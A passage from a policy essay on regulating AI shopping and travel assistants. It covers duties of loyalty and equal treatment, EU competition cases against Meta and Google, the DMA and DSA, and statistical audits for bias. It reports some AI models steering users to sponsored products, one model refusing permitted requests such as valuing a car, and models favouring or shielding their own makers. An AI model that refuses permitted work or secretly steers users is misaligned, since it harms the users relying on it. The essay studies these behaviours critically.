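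Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, also propose fiduciary duties. Under their proposal, an assistant would have to find the cheapest flight that fits the traveller's criteria, even if another flight paid the operator a larger kickback. They cite a University of Washington and Princeton study in which most AI models favoured sponsored products over identical cheaper ones. They also report that Walmart customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not. The Walmart figure is weaker evidence, since people planning a large shop may be more likely to ask for help.

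Owens and Law expect AI companies to object that their systems are too complex for anyone to guarantee loyalty. They answer that this is an argument against releasing the product. That is a good answer for kickbacks, which a company can refuse, but it is too strict for honest mistakes, which human agents also make.

*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, has the most detailed proposal. Companies that develop or deploy AI agents would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agents' decisions. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermined the users' interests. They would need users' consent before using data for anything beyond the users' instructions and before certain high-stakes actions.

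These duties would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. The brief also argues that courts are unlikely to impose the duties without a statute, because agency law requires the principal to control the agent directly, and users do not control OpenAI or Google. It proposes starting with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so hotel bookings might not be covered at first, although the brief's own example of steering is an assistant that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.

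In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose changing who controls the assistant. A "platform agent" is a go-between that a company runs in its own interest, while an "agent advocate" represents only its user. An advocate might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. A business such as a hotel could have its own representative, which would deal directly with the user's advocate.

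They ask governments to fund public access to computing power and capable open models, so that advocates do not depend on a company that might withdraw its model. Regulators would stop platforms from blocking AI agents and might require those platforms to provide interfaces. Portability rules would apply to AI agents from the start. Technical standards would let an agent prove who is responsible for it, and independent clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion.

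Many of these measures concern the platforms an assistant visits, so they do little to restrain the assistant's operator. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that a company selling advocates would face the same temptation to profit from its users and might later do so. Open models would make it easier for others to offer a replacement, but most people would still rely on a company to run their assistant.

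### Where loyalty and equal treatment conflict

Suppose an assistant's operator publishes a 12% commission and charges it to every hotel in Lyon. Common carrier rules could allow this, since all hotels pay the same rate. But the operator earns €24 on a €200 room and only €14.40 on a €120 room, so it has a reason to recommend expensive rooms. A duty of loyalty would forbid the operator to act on this conflict of interest, which remains even when all hotels are treated equally. A flat fee per booking would reduce the temptation.

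Suppose a small hotel refuses to pay. A carrier can turn away a customer who will not pay the standard rate, but a loyal assistant would have to consider the hotel anyway if it might suit the traveller best, or at least tell the traveller that it searches only hotels that pay.

The traveller may also dislike a particular hotel, and a loyal assistant would leave it off the shortlist. A rule that guaranteed every hotel equal exposure would prevent this, but a nondiscrimination rule need not, since a customer's own wishes are a good reason to treat hotels differently.

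A harder conflict arises when the hotel, which may have replaced its windows since the complaint, asks why it no longer appears. Under equal treatment it would probably get an explanation and a chance to appeal, but a loyal agent has to keep the guest's information confidential. The operator could tell the hotel how often noise had counted against it without naming anyone, though a hotel with very few guests could still work out who complained.

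If the operator runs its own travel service, a duty of loyalty and a nondiscrimination duty would both stop it from sending the traveller to that service when a rival offers the same room for less. The duties differ when the offers are equally good, because only the nondiscrimination duty would protect the rival. Under the Stanford proposal, the operator breaches its duty of loyalty only if it materially undermines the user's interests, so it could choose its own service whenever offers tie. This wouldn't harm the traveller making the booking, but the rival would lose every tied booking and might eventually close, leaving later travellers with less choice.

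Traditional agency law is stricter than the Stanford proposal because an agent generally needs the client's informed consent before selling them the agent's own goods, even at a fair price. But travellers might readily consent to an offer that costs them nothing extra, and the rival would then be no better off.

An operator violates both duties if, for its own benefit, it passes over a hotel that suits the traveller better. It might have taken a secret payment from another hotel, or it might want to fill a worse room on its own travel service or punish the hotel for working with a rival assistant. A legislature could ban these practices without first deciding whether the duty mainly protects the hotel or the traveller.

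### Can an assistant have one master?

Agency law treats each relationship as one between a principal and an agent. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents do not fit this pattern, because one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product, and all of them influence what the assistant does, along with the user who makes the request. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but largely hidden influence over an agent that supposedly acts for its user. Lee still wants to adapt agency law rather than abandon it.

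A statute could assign duties according to what each company does. The Stanford brief cites the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. If a travel startup built its assistant on Claude, the startup could be responsible for commissions it accepted and Anthropic for any bias it had trained into the model. Proving which company caused a bad recommendation would still be hard. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the law could shift the burden of proof to companies that control the relevant evidence.

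The law would also have to specify which assistants represent their users. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight. The agent works for the airline, and few people would expect it to recommend a competitor. Amazon's shopping assistant is a harder case because it can now also buy from other companies' websites on the customer's behalf.

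Complete loyalty to the user could be dangerous, because an assistant that ignored its developer's safety rules whenever a user objected might help with fraud. Some scholars call this the "AI henchman" problem. Human agents, too, are free to refuse unlawful instructions. But developers' rules often go further than the law, and an operator could describe a commercial restriction as a safety measure. A regulator would need to see the operator's instructions to the model to tell the difference.

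Users can also have competing interests. If two conference guests ask ChatGPT for the last quiet room, it cannot get the room for both. Estate agents face the same problem when two clients want one house. A duty of loyalty could stop the operator from favouring the more profitable guest.

### Waivers, vague requests and lock-in

*Agents Aren't Agents* notes that American courts generally let companies narrow their fiduciary duties by contract if the principal consents. Most users accept an assistant's terms without reading them. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted a defined duty of loyalty. The terms instead warned users about accuracy and limited the companies' liability.

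A statute can make the duties impossible to waive, as the AI AGENT Act would. California already forbids licensed talent agencies from splitting their fees with employers, even if their clients sign an agreement allowing it. Greenwood prefers that companies accept specific duties voluntarily. Legal software companies often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because the firm might otherwise lose the legal privilege protecting its clients' communications. This suggests that software companies can accept limited duties, but a law firm has more bargaining power to demand them than a person using an assistant to book a hotel.

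Disloyalty is harder to detect when a request is vague, as when the Lyon traveller asked for a room that was "not too expensive". Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer science and law both have ways of dealing with incomplete instructions, but that computer scientists have given less thought to loyalty. An assistant that honestly guesses €180 when the traveller meant €120 has not been disloyal. But if the operator earns more from the €180 room, it can use the vague request as an excuse for choosing that room. This is a reason to ban such commissions, since a regulator can check for a commission more easily than it can reconstruct what the traveller meant.

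The duty of care would have to cover honest mistakes, and it is less developed. Courts judge a lawyer against what competent lawyers do, but Cheong and colleagues note that AI agents have no comparable professional standard. Some failures are obvious without one. Owens and Law mention a viral video in which a user asked an assistant to negotiate for a $5 loaf of bread and ended up with a $400 one. Asking the user to confirm would catch many such errors, although an assistant that asked about every detail would save little time.

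A duty of loyalty also does not by itself help users leave. Kapoor and colleagues expect people to find it hard to replace an assistant that has learned about them for years. This applies even to an assistant that has never taken a commission, and users may share more with a trustworthy assistant, making it harder to replace.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, bases fiduciary duties partly on the developer's control over the assistant's memory. One could argue from this that a loyal operator must help its users leave, much as a lawyer must generally hand over a departing client's file. But a client's file does not contain everything the lawyer has learned about the client, and a departing user may most miss the preferences the assistant has inferred. Hubbard, like Kapoor and colleagues, adds measures to promote competition instead of relying on loyalty alone.

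### How researchers have tested loyalty

Users rarely sue over hidden breaches that do each of them little harm, so Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits alone could enforce a duty of loyalty. Regulators would need a way to find breaches themselves.

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals*, which Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned, turns fiduciary duties into behaviour a tester can observe. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, instructions based on a written contract and a list of the user's permissions. The contract required loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and the permissions included approved vendors and a $200 limit on each purchase.

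The model then answered 47 requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Seven automated checks tested for specific behaviour, such as disclosing a commission or asking the user to confirm a purchase. A larger model, GPT-4o, also compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do. In one scenario, the user wanted a television for under $800 and the agent would earn a 3% commission on certain sales. The agent could pass by recommending the best television on its merits and disclosing the commission, or by excluding the products that paid a commission and explaining why.

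In the April 2026 run, the model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. Greenwood attributes the seven consumer failures to the model refusing requests it was allowed to carry out. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that its authority covered only transactions with certain vendors. It refused to recommend a restaurant for a similar reason. It apparently treated limits on what it could buy as limits on what it could discuss. Human agents also have to do the job they accept, so an assistant that refuses whenever it is unsure is not a good fiduciary.

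One of the failures is debatable. The model declined, on privacy grounds, to generate a credit report on a named person for a bank. Under the scoring guide, it should have produced the report with appropriate care, but many people would prefer the refusal.

The results provide little evidence about whether the model resists commissions, because only three of the 47 scenarios gave the automated check a conflict of interest to assess. The model passed all three, but a model that gave in half the time would pass all three one time in eight. An earlier version of the test also counted a pass in a scenario where the check had no conflict to detect. Greenwood corrected this before the April run by marking such cases as not applicable.

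The model also had explicit instructions to be loyal, so the test measured whether it could carry out a duty that its operator wanted it to follow, but the law is mainly aimed at operators that have a reason to want something else. To investigate such an operator, a regulator would have to test the finished product with the operator's real instructions and commission agreements. The regulator could repeat the Lyon request many times, changing only which hotel paid the commission, and see whether the recommendation changed.

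## The case against new duties

Competition authorities can already demand an operator's internal instructions and commission agreements when they suspect an abuse. Opponents of new duties want authorities to use those powers case by case instead of binding every large assistant in advance. The International Center for Law & Economics sets out much of their case in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper on AI agents and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). The paper argues that the market is still unsettled and that rules written now could suppress useful experiments.

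### Is the market correcting itself?

ICLE argues that the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests established technology companies can't simply carry their dominance into AI. Both obtained computing power through partnerships with larger companies. Developers can also train models on smaller or artificially generated datasets, which makes a large company's private data less of an advantage. ICLE doubts that one company will take the whole market, because one user gains little directly when another joins.

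AI assistants' shares of use have changed quickly. Similarweb, a web analytics firm, put ChatGPT's share of visits to AI assistants' websites at about 87% in January 2025 and about 68% a year later, while Gemini's rose from about 5% to 18%. Sensor Tower's figures also count app users, so they aren't directly comparable, but they show the same trend. An operator that can lose almost 20 percentage points of share in a year has a reason to treat its users well.

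But most of the share ChatGPT lost on Similarweb's measure went to Google, which already owned Android, the Chrome browser and the leading search engine. ChatGPT and Google's combined share fell only from about 92% to 86%. Claude's growth is better evidence that a newcomer can still break into the market without a phone operating system or search engine of its own.

An assistant can also lose share while gaining users, as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's count of EU users for ChatGPT's search function passed 120 million in late 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, and later reached 159.1 million. ChatGPT's share probably fell because many people trying an assistant for the first time chose Gemini. Operators are therefore competing hard for new users, but the figures are weak evidence of whether a mistreated user would switch. Competition for new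 users will also weaken as fewer people are left who have not chosen an assistant.

### How new duties could do harm

A company that must share what it builds keeps less of the benefit. The European telecommunications research found that stronger access rules reduced investment by established companies, and the same could happen with assistants. If OpenAI had to let rival assistants into ChatGPT on equal terms, it might spend less on features that would make rivals want access. The telephone evidence is only a rough guide, however, because improving software costs far less than laying a second set of cables.

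Detailed rules also tend to fit the last generation of products. ICLE points out that nearly every obligation in the DMA stems from a practice that competition authorities had already investigated at a particular large company. EU lawmakers signed the DMA in September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A rule on assistants could become outdated quickly too. If a law passed in October 2025 had required shops to support the leading shopping protocol, it would have favoured the one from OpenAI and Stripe, because Google did not publish its rival until the following January.

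Legislators can reduce this risk by stating a general duty and leaving the technical details to a standards body, as Senator Warner's draft does. But companies would then have to wait for the standards before they knew exactly what to build.

ICLE also worries that regulators will misjudge market power while the technology is changing. If regulators classify AI services as core platform services, the product categories the DMA covers, developers may have less freedom to experiment with functions and designs. This harm would be hard to measure because nobody can count the products that companies never released.

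ICLE concedes that waiting is risky too, because new gatekeepers could become entrenched before policymakers respond, and that the DMA's own reasoning supports extending it to new AI companies. It sensibly wants authorities to act "early, but not too early", but offers no way to tell when that is. It would eventually prefer a separate competition framework for AI, but does not specify the rules. Its paper is therefore a stronger argument against copying today's platform rules than against ever adding new ones.

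### The French recommendations

France's competition authority sees more danger in the agent layer than ICLE does, but it also starts from existing law. In its July 2026 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence recommends that public authorities fully apply current rules and turn first to soft law (guidance and other non-binding measures). If new legislation is needed, the Autorité says it should come from the EU rather than individual countries. Most companies and organisations in the consultation wanted a stable framework, partly because writing new rules takes too long for a field that changes so quickly.

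The authority says competition officials should watch large technology companies' investments in rival developers, and whether people can in practice replace the assistant that came with their phone or software. It also asks officials to examine the settings that affect how assistants choose, rank and recommend services, and therefore whether the hotel in Lyon reaches the shortlist.

The authority asks the companies themselves for interoperability and portability. It says large companies should let other developers' assistants work with their services, and users should be able to change assistants "without significant loss of information or functionality". It also wants the companies writing commerce standards to work openly, so that no dominant operator controls the standards.

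A request may be enough when openness also benefits the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gained from common protocols, since each could reach more services with less work. A request is less likely to work when a company would lose by complying. An operator has little reason to make it easy for its most valuable users to leave, and Meta had little reason to keep promoting rival assistants inside WhatsApp. The French approach therefore depends on whether competition authorities can force a company to act when soft law fails. Five weeks before the opinion appeared, the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants.

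### The WhatsApp case

WhatsApp has an interface that lets businesses connect their own systems and talk to customers in the app. Online travel agents use it, and AI assistants once used it on similar terms. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, named ChatGPT, Perplexity and the smaller assistants Luzia and Poke as examples in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

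On October 15, 2025, Meta announced terms that would ban general-purpose assistants from this interface starting January 15, 2026, leaving only Meta's own assistant. The Italian competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built that assistant into WhatsApp. It widened its case to include the new terms and imposed interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*.

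The European Commission opened its own investigation on December 4, covering the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) except Italy. On February 9 it told Meta that the ban appeared to break competition law and that it intended to impose interim measures. Meta replied on March 2 and two days later offered to readmit rival assistants for a fee.

The offer did not satisfy the Commission. In April it provisionally found that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and it extended its investigation to Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. Ribera later said that competitors could not afford to keep paying the fee, but did not give the amount.

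On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access. To impose interim measures, it must show that a company appears "at first sight" to have broken competition law, and that without urgent action, competition could suffer serious and irreparable harm. It does not have to prove the infringement to the standard of a final decision.

The European Commission describes how it applied this test in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). It made a preliminary finding that Meta had held a dominant position in consumer messaging since at least January 2023 and had abused that position by denying rivals access to an interface that it had built for other companies and previously opened to them. The Commission considered the matter urgent because small companies and newcomers could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants, but might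 lose that chance before it reached a final decision.

Meta had five working days to restore the conditions that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access. The order lasts until the Commission's final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

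In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Chan reports Meta's objection that the order would let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Meta called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". The objection is partly reasonable, because ChatGPT has far more users than Meta's assistant and hardly needs a subsidy. But the order also covers companies that are much less able to afford the fee, and a rule that admitted them while excluding OpenAI would be harder to justify under a law that protects competition.

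The Commission published the full decision on October 20. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta had argued that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that its fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, so the order still binds Meta unless the court intervenes. No ruling was public by early December 2026, and the main investigation has no deadline.

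The court might be receptive. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, the court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures. The law firm Steptoe notes that Meta can argue its rivals face no irreparable harm. ChatGPT's growth would support that argument, though Luzia and Poke would find it harder to replace the users they reached through WhatsApp.

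The Commission issued its order just under eight months after Meta's announcement, which is good evidence that it can act under existing law before a market settles. But it had used interim measures under its current powers only once before, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Rival assistants also went without free access for almost five months before the order.

The Commission had unusually favorable facts. WhatsApp's huge user base made dominance easier to establish, and Meta had published the exclusion in its terms. Meta had also admitted assistants before, so the Commission could restore the old arrangement without designing a new one. A hotel that an assistant left off its shortlist without disclosing it would have none of these advantages.

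### When EU law requires access

Meta's claim that assistants could manage without WhatsApp draws on an old limit on European competition law. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU Court of Justice refused to give a small Austrian newspaper automatic access to a larger rival's home delivery network. A company could generally demand such access only if the access was indispensable, and the newspaper could instead use the post, shops or its own delivery service.

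The Court of Justice narrowed that limit on February 25, 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The energy company Enel had an app called JuicePass that helped drivers find and book charging points for electric cars. In 2018 Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the work needed to create a suitable template, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €100 million.

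The court held that Google's refusal could be an abuse even though Android Auto was not indispensable to JuicePass, which drivers could still use on their phones. If a dominant company has built a platform for other companies as well as itself, refusing interoperability can be an abuse even when access would only make the other company's app more attractive. The authority still has to show that the refusal could harm competition.

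A dominant company can justify refusing access if granting it would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible for other reasons. If the only obstacle is that no template exists, the company must create one within a reasonable time. It may charge an appropriate price that reflects its costs and allows it some benefit from its investment.

The judgment helps the Commission because Meta built WhatsApp's business interface for outsiders. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether access is indispensable, but the Commission can now argue that it doesn't have to prove that it is. Meta can point out that the judgment allows a fair charge, so the Commission may find it harder to require free access permanently than to restore it during an investigation.

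The same reasoning could one day apply to an assistant's operator. OpenAI has opened ChatGPT to other companies' apps, so if it were dominant, it could find it hard to refuse access to a travel company that competed with one of its partners. An operator that allowed only its own apps could still rely on *Bronner*.

That difference gives opponents of access duties a good argument. Some owners may keep their platforms closed to avoid the legal claims that opening them could bring. Steptoe adds that authorities can condemn the withdrawal of access more easily than a first refusal, which gives companies another reason to hesitate before experimenting with openness. But the argument also counts against relying on competition law alone, because a standing duty that covered both open and closed assistants would not penalise the company that opened first.

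### The narrower American rule

Rival assistants would have a weaker claim in the United States, where *Trinko* left even monopolists largely free to choose their partners. The best precedent for them is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). For years, the owner of three ski mountains had sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales to hurt its competitor.

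Meta also ended an existing arrangement, but assistants had been using the interface for free, so their developers would struggle to show that Meta had sacrificed profits to exclude them. In 2021, a federal judge took a narrow view of such claims in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook (now Meta), holding that the company could lawfully have a general policy of denying competitors access to its interfaces.

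The claim that existing law is enough rests on much less law in the United States than in Europe. The Ninth Circuit's decision in Perplexity's favour created no right to connect, so it doesn't remove that difference.

### Would existing law help the hotel?

The WhatsApp and Android Auto cases concern access that platforms owe to other companies' products, including assistants. The Lyon hotel would need a case against an assistant's operator, which competition authorities would first have to find dominant. EU courts generally presume dominance when a company has held at least half of a market for some time. ChatGPT's worldwide share has already fallen below half, by Sensor Tower's count. An authority could still find OpenAI dominant with a smaller share or in a narrower market, but OpenAI could cite Google's rapid growth as evidence against dominance.

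If the Commission found Google dominant in assistants and Gemini favoured Google's own hotel search, the Commission could rely on its earlier case about Google's shopping service. The Commission opened that case in 2010, reached its decision in 2017 and won the last appeal only in September 2024. A new case could move faster with that precedent, but the Commission would still have to establish what Gemini did and how it affected competition.

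Competition law fits less well if the operator has no hotel business but favours hotels that pay it. ICLE notes that assistants could become gatekeepers without favouring their own products. It cites this as a reason to doubt that the DMA suits AI, but the same possibility makes it equally doubtful that the competition cases on self-preferencing will be enough.

Consumer law may help in that situation. EU rules already prohibit companies from hiding payments for a higher place in search results, and they define ranking broadly enough that an assistant's shortlist could qualify. The French authority wants consumer officials to enforce such rules and adapt them if necessary. Under these rules, the traveller would learn about a commission, but the hotel that refused to pay it would not gain a right to appear.

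### Can the DMA reach an assistant's operator?

The DMA avoids the need to prove dominance in each case, but it did not help in the WhatsApp dispute, even though Meta is already a gatekeeper. The DMA's messaging rules require WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services but not with AI assistants, and Steptoe finds no other obligation that covered Meta's conduct. This supports ICLE's view that competition law's broad language adapts better to new products than a list of specific rules.

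The DMA is, however, more flexible about assistants than its critics sometimes suggest. Its core platform services include virtual assistants, defined as software that handles spoken, written or other requests and uses them to give access to other services or control connected devices. Legislators probably had Siri and Alexa in mind, but an assistant that books hotel rooms also seems to fit. The law firm Hausfeld makes a similar argument in *Regulating artificial intelligence*. A product that only answered questions would fit less well. ICLE reports that scholars disagree over whether the Commission should stretch the existing categories or add a new one.

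The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of size and reach:

- It has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year.
- It offers the same core platform service in at least three EU countries.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
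- The service has met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

OpenAI easily passes the DMA's market value test, and ChatGPT has far more than the required 45 million EU users, but it could have too few business users to qualify. For a virtual assistant, the DMA counts developers that offer an app or function through it, so a hotel that ChatGPT finds on the web would not count, however much it depended on ChatGPT. For a search engine, the DMA counts businesses whose websites appear in the index, so the hotel probably would count.

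The Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after a market investigation, including one it expects to become entrenched soon. A company above them can argue that its service is not an important gateway. Apple did this successfully for Apple Ads and Apple Maps in February 2026, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*.

In April 2026 the European Commission finished its first review of the DMA. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the law remains fit for purpose and needs no revision. It lists seven gatekeepers with 23 core platform services, none of which is a virtual assistant. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says that the Commission will still assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants under the existing law, although Ramzanali and Wheeler described the outcome as a decision against extending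 the DMA to generative AI.

The European Parliament took a similar position two days after the review. In its resolution, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Parliament asks the Commission to use its current powers before lawmakers reopen the law, unless enforcement gaps or major market changes clearly justify reopening it. It also calls AI assistants new gateways to information and commerce and asks the Commission to examine whether gatekeepers use them unfairly. Its examples, such as Gemini, Siri and Amazon's Rufus, all belong to existing gatekeepers, so the resolution is less useful to a business worried about ChatGPT.

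The EU has since designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals mainly with harmful content and other risks to society. On August 31 the Commission named it a very large online search engine. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to assess those risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The DSA will not require it to admit rival assistants or treat hotels equally. Some reports confused the two laws. *ChatGPT and Roblox in the EU’s sights* (Bonini, 2026) described the expected designation as a DMA one, while *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU’s strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026) correctly placed it under the DSA.

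The DSA decision could still lead to a DMA designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the DMA also covers search engines, so the Commission might designate ChatGPT as one if it meets the other conditions. ChatGPT might not meet the three-year test, because OpenAI launched its search function only in late 2024. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a DMA designation for any assistant.

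If the European Commission designated an AI assistant as a virtual assistant under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the operator would take on several of the duties that advocates want. It could not rank its own services above similar ones from other companies, and would have to rank services on fair and nondiscriminatory conditions. It would have to give other companies' services the same access to the assistant's features as its own, for free. Users could transfer their data continuously and in real time. Europe may therefore need a designation more than a new statute, although the DMA would not impose a duty of loyalty.

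Designation would not guarantee quick results. In March 2024 the Commission began investigating whether Google Search breaches the DMA by favouring Google's own services, including its hotel search. That investigation was still open when the Commission published its review more than two years later.

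## Can an assistant that must choose treat services equally?

A railway could comply with the Interstate Commerce Act by charging every farmer the same published rate for a carload of wheat. An assistant that names three hotels in Lyon has to leave out all the others, and people use it because it narrows their options. A nondiscrimination duty for assistants therefore has to specify what the operator must keep equal while the assistant chooses.

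### Five meanings of equal treatment

The duty could have at least five meanings, and outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Meaning | What it would require in Lyon | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to be considered | Any hotel that meets published conditions can enter the pool | Whether the assistant can find and book a test hotel, but not how seriously it compared it |
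| Equal criteria | Price, distance and reviews count the same way for every hotel | Whether changing only a name changes the choice |
| No self-preferencing | The operator's own travel site gets no advantage over a rival | The same test, using the operator's own name |
| No undisclosed payment | Users learn of any payment that influenced the shortlist | Whether labels appear, but not whether an unlabelled hotel paid |
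| Equal outcomes | Every hotel appears equally often | How often each hotel appears |

Outcomes are easy to count, but requiring equal outcomes would stop the assistant from favoring the hotels that best suit the guest. If 300 hotels met the guest's basic conditions and the assistant named three at a time, each would have to appear in 1% of answers, however noisy or expensive it was. The requirement makes more sense for ties. When two travel sites sell the same room at the same price, the assistant could alternate between them, which would protect the rival site in a case where a duty of loyalty does not.

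Equal access to consideration is easier to defend, but it may do little for a small hotel. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) reports that AI agents browsing a copy of a news site never scrolled past the second screen. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market where AI agents shopping for customers dealt with agents representing restaurants and contractors. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

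Longer lists also led to worse purchases. In one set of tests, returning 100 search results instead of three cut the benefit to customers by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% for GPT-4o, the least affected model. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but lawmakers who enlarge the pool of services cannot assume that assistants will search it well.

The models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. An operator could apply the same rule to every hotel and still put one with a slow booking system at a serious and unfair disadvantage.

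### A name-swap audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant favours its operator's travel site, Site A, over a rival, Site B. She writes 400 different hotel requests. For each one, she asks the assistant to choose between two offers of the same room, with the same price, reviews and cancellation terms, that differ only in the seller's name. She lists each site first in half of the trials.

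If the names made no difference, each site would win about 200 times. Suppose Site A wins 228 times and Site B 172:

gap = 228/400 − 172/400 = 57% − 43% = 14 percentage points

An unbiased assistant would rarely split its choices exactly in half, so the auditor needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. For a choice between two equal offers, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√n, where n is the number of trials, which here gives 1/√400, or 5 points. The true gap is probably within two standard errors of the result, between about 4 and 24 points. An unbiased assistant would produce a gap of 14 points or more in about one audit in 200.

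Smaller gaps require much larger samples. The auditor needs about 7.84/g² trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size g at the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. That means 196 trials for a gap of 20 points, 784 for 10 points and 3,136 for 5 points. A gap of 2 points would take 19,600 trials, yet it could matter commercially, because in a million bookings it would give Site A 10,000 more than an even split.

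The auditor also needs many different requests. If she asked only 40 questions, ten times each, the answers to the same question would tend to agree. If the correlation between those answers were 0.5, her 400 trials would contain about as much information as 73 independent ones. The standard error would rise to about 12 points, and she could no longer distinguish a 14-point gap from chance. She would also get, on average, about one false alarm for every 20 unbiased pairs of sites she tests.

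### Why an assistant might prefer one name

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar test on 12 models. The researchers first had the models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers, and identified which websites each model preferred when the results met the same requirements. They then swapped the website names within pairs of results while keeping the titles and text fixed.

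For shopping, models chose the same item 19 to 65 percentage points more often under the name of a site they preferred than under one they tended to avoid. For hotels, the gap ranged from 2.5 to 24 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 13-point gap for hotels was not statistically significant, but a 6-point gap for one of Alibaba's Qwen models was, so an auditor cannot judge a gap by its size alone.

These preferences sometimes outweighed the user's request. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one result met one more requirement than the other and the model chose only one of the two. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. None of the 12 models was among the strongest of late 2026. But newer versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama had stronger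 preferences than older ones, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

A gap may reflect real differences in quality. Site A might give refunds more readily, and a sensible traveller would take that into account even if the offer didn't mention it. When the listing gave no price, some models in the study chose a preferred shop because they assumed it was cheap. Adding the same price to both listings reduced the preference in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. An auditor should therefore put as many relevant facts as possible into both offers, although a reputation for honouring bookings is hard to equalise this way.

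Training data can also create a preference that nobody intended. Song and colleagues trained three small models on choices between products from invented shops. One shop's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. When the two products were equally good, the models still chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Training on balanced examples also reduced an existing bias, bringing the models' preference for Amazon close to an even split.

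A law would have to say whether this kind of bias counts as discrimination. If it covered only deliberate favouritism, Site B would have no remedy for a handicap that the operator could correct. Covering every unexplained gap would make operators responsible for reputations that formed across the whole web. A reasonable middle course would require operators to correct a large gap once an audit finds it, without treating the gap as proof of wrongdoing.

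The auditor can repeat the test on other companies' assistants to check for favouritism by the operator. If Gemini preferred Google's travel site by 14 points and ChatGPT and Claude preferred it by 12, the site's general reputation would explain most of Gemini's preference. If the other two showed no preference, favouritism by Google would be a more likely explanation. In the study, all 12 models preferred Walmart to the average site and ten preferred Booking.com. Competing companies built these models, so shared training data is a likelier cause than a favour to a partner.

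An assistant might even favour its operator's own service by accident. In word-association tests reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly linked positive words with their own makers and those companies' chief executives. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some models play down controversies involving their makers. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that some models forecast AI progress more optimistically when a post named their own maker, but Gemini was less optimistic. These findings give a reason to audit shopping assistants, but none of the tests involved a purchase, so they do not show that Gemini would favour Google's hotel search.

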